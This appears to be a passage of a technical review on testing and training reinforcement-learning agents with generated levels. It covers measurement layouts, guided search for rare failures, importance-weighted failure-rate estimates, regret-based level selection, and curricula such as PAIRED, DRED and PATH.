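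It could not spot the "fraudsters", which imitated object permanence with a simpler trick, such as going to where they last saw the food. As with CoinRun's coin, the trick and the real ability produced the same test results.

Because the layout had no label for the type of task, the second team misjudged another agent. The agent tracked food well when it was hidden under a cup, but passed only 10% of the other object-permanence tasks. The cup tasks happened to be the only object-permanence tasks without platforms, so the team concluded that the agent had trouble with platforms and lacked object permanence.

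For the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on labelled features, the typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for all 30 agents. But the error for eyesight was larger for the 13, at 0.24 compared with 0.16, so complete labels did not improve every estimate.

More random levels may not separate features that the generator tends to combine. In a simple linear model with two features, a correlation of r between them multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by

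1 / (1 − r²)

If two level features have a correlation of 0.9, the tester needs about 5 times as many levels to estimate their separate effects as precisely as if they were uncorrelated. With a correlation of 0.99, the tester needs about 50 times as many. If every level with lava also has a ramp and no other level does, the tester can't tell which of them causes the failures, however many levels they use.

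If the generator sometimes separates the two features, the tester can generate many levels and keep a balanced selection. Suppose 1% of levels have lava but no ramp. To get 278 of them, the tester has to generate about 27,800 levels but only has to run the agent on the 278. This is practical if a program can read the labels from the level, but much less so if a person has to look at each one.

Researchers have since applied measurement layouts to other kinds of agents, including groups of interacting agents in *Beyond the high score* (2025). *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) used them on language-model agents in scenarios where the participants' interests partly conflict. The layouts predicted scores about as well as linear regression and less well than XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. For some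 agents, every method did worse than the baseline prediction. The researchers kept only the labels that correlated with lower scores and treated each as a source of difficulty. But a harmless feature can correlate with lower scores only because it often appears alongside a difficult one.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that some of its 16 capability demands tended to be high on the same test items. It also notes that results from one agent can't show whether an ability counts for more in the test or the agent has more of it. Fitting many agents together could help, though part of the original method's appeal was that it needed only one agent.

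### Finding rare failures

Labels are little help if the agent fails too rarely for any pattern to appear. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied a simulated humanoid that learned to stand without falling. Whether it fell depended on its starting pose, and it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one fall, which is more episodes than the agent needed for its entire training.

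The researchers made the search faster by using data from training. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen much more often, so the researchers trained a network on those falls to predict how dangerous each starting pose was. To look for a failure in the final agent, they drew a batch of random poses, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted danger, and repeated this until the agent fell. They did the same with a simulated car on randomly generated tracks, where hitting a wall counted as a failure. The table gives the number of episodes needed, with the median of five agents for finding a failure:

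| Task | One failure, random testing | One failure, guided search | Failure rate, random testing | Failure rate, guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The last two columns show how many episodes it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of 3 with 95% reliability. For the humanoid, guided search cut the expected time to find a fall from 77 hours to 6 minutes, not counting the 70 minutes it took to train the network.

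The method relies on the final agent failing in similar ways to its earlier versions. If late training introduced a new weakness, the network would have had no examples of it.

### Why a failure is not a failure rate

A search deliberately picks dangerous levels, so the share of failures it finds is a poor guide to how often the agent fails on ordinary ones. Suppose one level in 1,000 has a narrow bridge, and the agent fails on 40% of those levels and never on any others. Its true failure rate is 0.04%, but if a search picks bridge levels half the time, the agent will fail in 20% of the tests.

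The tester can correct for this by giving each result a weight. If p(x) is the probability that the generator produces level x, and q(x) is the probability that the search picks it, the estimated failure rate over n tests is

p̂ = (1/n) × Σ [p(xₜ)/q(xₜ)] × cₜ

where cₜ is 1 if the agent failed in test t and 0 otherwise. In the example, each bridge level has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and 20% × 0.002 gives the correct rate of 0.04%.

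q(x) is rarely known for a search, so Uesato and colleagues estimated failure rates differently. They drew levels from the original generator and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted danger. A level with a predicted danger of 0.01 had a 10% chance of being kept, and one with 0.81 had a 90% chance. They could then calculate the weights from the predictions. This works even with a generator that accepts only a seed, as long as the network that predicts danger can take the resulting level as input.

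The weights are correct even if the predictions are poor, as long as every level where the agent might fail has some chance of being selected. But if the network gives a dangerous kind of level a very low score, the sample will usually contain no levels of that kind, and the estimate will be too low.

Estimating the failure rate also helps researchers choose between agents. When the researchers tested 50 versions of the humanoid with random episodes, 36 never fell, so they could not rank those 36. Guided sampling produced falls in the weaker versions and helped the researchers choose an agent that was more than three times as reliable.

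### Searching for many kinds of failure

A search for an agent's failures is of limited use if it finds a hundred that are nearly identical. In *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments*, Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) searched for mazes that differed from one another and made an agent behave in different ways. They sorted mazes into a grid by the number of wall squares and the average length of the agent's path, and tried to find a solvable maze for every cell.

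Running the agent 50 times in every candidate maze would have been slow, so the researchers trained a network to predict where the agent would go. The search used these predictions to fill a provisional grid with promising mazes. The researchers then ran the real agent on a selection of them, stored the true results and retrained the network. After about 34,000 real evaluations, their collection was as good as one that took 100,000 evaluations without the network. The real runs were still essential, because the network's predictions of path length were off by an average of 97 steps on a scale from 0 to 648.

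A tester who judged difficulty by the number of walls would have misjudged two of the mazes. The agent ran out of time after getting stuck in the top half of one with very few walls, but it reached the goal in the other, which was cluttered and full of dead ends.

Samvelyan used a similar search on TiZero, an agent that had trained for 45 days to control a football team in a video game. Each level was a starting position for the ball and 20 players. The search divided the pitch into 160 areas and compared TiZero with 51 other players, made up of 48 earlier versions of itself and three simple built-in bots. For each combination of ball area and rival player, it kept the position with the highest estimated regret:

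Regret ≈ (rival's result against TiZero) − (TiZero's result against itself)

Scoring a goal counted as 1 and conceding one as −1. The search then shifted the players and ball slightly, played the new position four times, and kept it if the average regret was higher.

TiZero was better than its rivals on random positions, but they scored against it about 70% of the time on positions the search selected. Watching these games revealed specific mistakes. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, shot from narrow angles and sometimes shot into its own goal. It also failed to stop an opponent who moved slowly with the ball.

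The 70% figure is not TiZero's failure rate in matches, and the search had no weights to convert it into one. Some of the positions may never occur in a real match. The search also tended to keep positions where the rival had been lucky. If a rival scores from a position half the time, it will score in all four games about 6% of the time, and a search that tries thousands of positions will find many such cases. Replaying the selected positions would show which weaknesses are real.

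These searches for varied levels also need more access than the guided sampling of the humanoid's starting poses. They improve a level by making small changes, such as adding a wall or moving a player, which is impossible when only the seed can be changed.

### Changing which levels the agent trains on

Some methods use an agent's failures to choose its next training levels. They usually select levels with high estimated regret, as in the work on wrong goals.

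A method called PAIRED estimates regret using a second agent. A "teacher" network builds a level, both agents play it, and the teacher's reward is the second agent's return minus the first agent's. If the second agent scores 0.9 and the first scores 0.2, the reward is 0.7. If the level is impossible, both agents score 0 and the reward is 0, so training does not favour impossible levels.

Samvelyan reports a test of PAIRED in MiniHack in which the teacher could place four objects, such as walls, lava, monsters and locked doors, in a 5×5 room. The first agent trained only in these small rooms, but it improved at the hardest two-room version of MultiRoom, where agents trained directly on the task had made no progress. The training therefore carried over to a larger, unfamiliar layout, but the experiment does not show which objects mattered, because the teacher could vary them all together.

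Prioritised level replay needs much less control over the generator. It stores levels the agent has already played, scores each by how much the agent could still learn from it, and replays the high-scoring ones more often. One common score measures how far the agent's returns differed from what its critic predicted. Levels the agent has not played recently also get some extra weight, since their scores may be out of date. The method only has to recreate levels it has seen before, and a seed is enough for that. Samvelyan warns that estimates of regret can be misleading, for example when an agent does badly on a level through bad luck.

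### How training can drift from the target

Replaying some levels more than others changes the mix of levels that the agent learns from. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects of this in Procgen with the usual 200 training levels. Prioritised replay reduced the generalisation gap overall, but in 3 of the 16 games it lowered scores on the training levels without improving test scores.

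In one of those games, Miner, they tried adding more training levels. With ordinary random sampling, test scores rose. With prioritised replay, the gap shrank only because the training scores fell. The agent was still doing well on the mix of levels it practised on, but this was no longer the mix that the researchers cared about. They measure the difference with a "shift-induced gap":

ShiftGap(π) = Σ P(i) × J(π, i) − (1/N) × Σ J(π, i)

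P(i) is how often the method picks training level i, J(π, i) is the agent's average return on it, and N is the number of training levels. Suppose 10% of the levels have a river, but the method picks river levels 60% of the time. If the agent scores 0.9 on those and 0.5 on the rest, it averages 0.74 on the levels it practises on and 0.54 on the training set as a whole. The shift-induced gap is therefore 0.20. If the agent also scores 0.54 on the test levels, the ordinary generalisation gap is zero and doesn't reflect this shift.

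Methods that create new levels can stray further from the original training levels. Garcin and colleagues designed a grid world in which moss tends to be near the goal and lava tends to be far from it, so a good agent should follow the moss. Methods such as ACCEL, which edits levels freely, can produce levels that lack or reverse this pattern. Agents trained with these methods had a small generalisation gap but did badly on both the original training levels and the test levels.

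DRED, the proposed solution, trains a network on 512 example levels and uses it to generate similar ones. Agents train on the generated levels and also on the original examples, especially early in training. On 2,048 unseen levels, DRED's agents earned 1.2 times the return of the next best method. On levels with nine times the area, they solved three times as many as the next best method.

This result seems to conflict with the work on wrong goals, where regret-based training helped because it found levels that broke the usual pattern. But the designers wanted different things in the two cases. The coin's fixed position in CoinRun was a misleading shortcut, while the pattern in the moss world was part of the task. No method can distinguish these cases using only the training levels, so somebody has to decide which patterns the agent should rely on.

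### An ordered curriculum for Leaper

In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Chen (2026) used measured features to decide the order of training. Their method, PATH, arranges levels in a network of steps from easier to harder. The agent moves on from a level once it reaches a target score, or starts again elsewhere if it makes too little progress. PATH first chooses routes at random, then concentrates on areas with high estimated regret.

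One of their tests used Leaper, the Procgen game whose traffic lanes a researcher normally can't set. They measured four features in each of 300 training levels: the top speed of the cars, the top speed of the logs, and the numbers of road and river lanes. They split each feature into three grades, which gave 3⁴ = 81 groups. The agent started in the easiest group, and each step made one feature harder. These are the results on 100 unseen levels, averaged over five training runs:

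| Method | Levels solved | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| PATH | 66% | 4 points |
| Random sampling | 57% | 13 points |
| ACCEL | 51% | 16 points |
| Prioritised level replay | 45% | 8 points |

PATH's lead over random sampling is 9 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 14 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. PATH had a clearer advantage in a two-legged walking task with explicit terrain settings, where its average return across six kinds of terrain was 246, compared with 152 for ACCEL.

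The Leaper test also provides limited evidence about hidden parameters, because Liu and Chen read the four features through C-Procgen, which exposes them. They argue that a researcher could measure the same features by watching the game, but they did not try it. They also report only the overall success rate, although their labels would have let them check whether fast cars or extra lanes caused more failures.

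PATH depends on the order of the levels. In a test on small mazes, replacing some of its steps with jumps to random levels lowered its success rate from 76% with no random jumps to 67% with 10% random jumps, 53% with 30% and 43% with 50%. A tester who orders levels by a feature that doesn't affect difficulty may lose much of the method's benefit.

### What each approach requires and can establish

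| Approach | What the tester needs | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement layouts | Labels for all the features that matter, which must also vary separately | An explanation of the agent's failures, which the tester can check by predicting results on new levels |
| Weighted sampling of dangerous levels | Random levels, and a way to predict danger from each one | An estimate of the failure rate on the generator's own levels |
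| Search for varied failures | Levels that a program can edit | Proof that particular failures exist |
| Prioritised level replay | The ability to recreate a level | A comparison of training methods on a stated test set |
| PAIRED or ACCEL | Levels that a program can build or edit | The same kind of comparison |
| PATH | Features or edits that put levels in order of difficulty | The same kind of comparison |

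A tester can combine these approaches. The nearly empty maze where an agent failed shows that a failure exists, but not what causes it. To find the cause, the tester could remove one wall at a time, or move the goal, and rerun the agent after each change. If removing a certain wall fixes the problem, the tester could label that arrangement of walls in a large random sample of mazes and measure how often it occurs and how often the agent fails there.

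A tester who can only choose seeds can search for levels that differ in the right way, but there may not be any. In the original CoinRun, every seed would get the same label for the coin's position, so searching or reweighting the seeds could not produce a level with the coin somewhere else.
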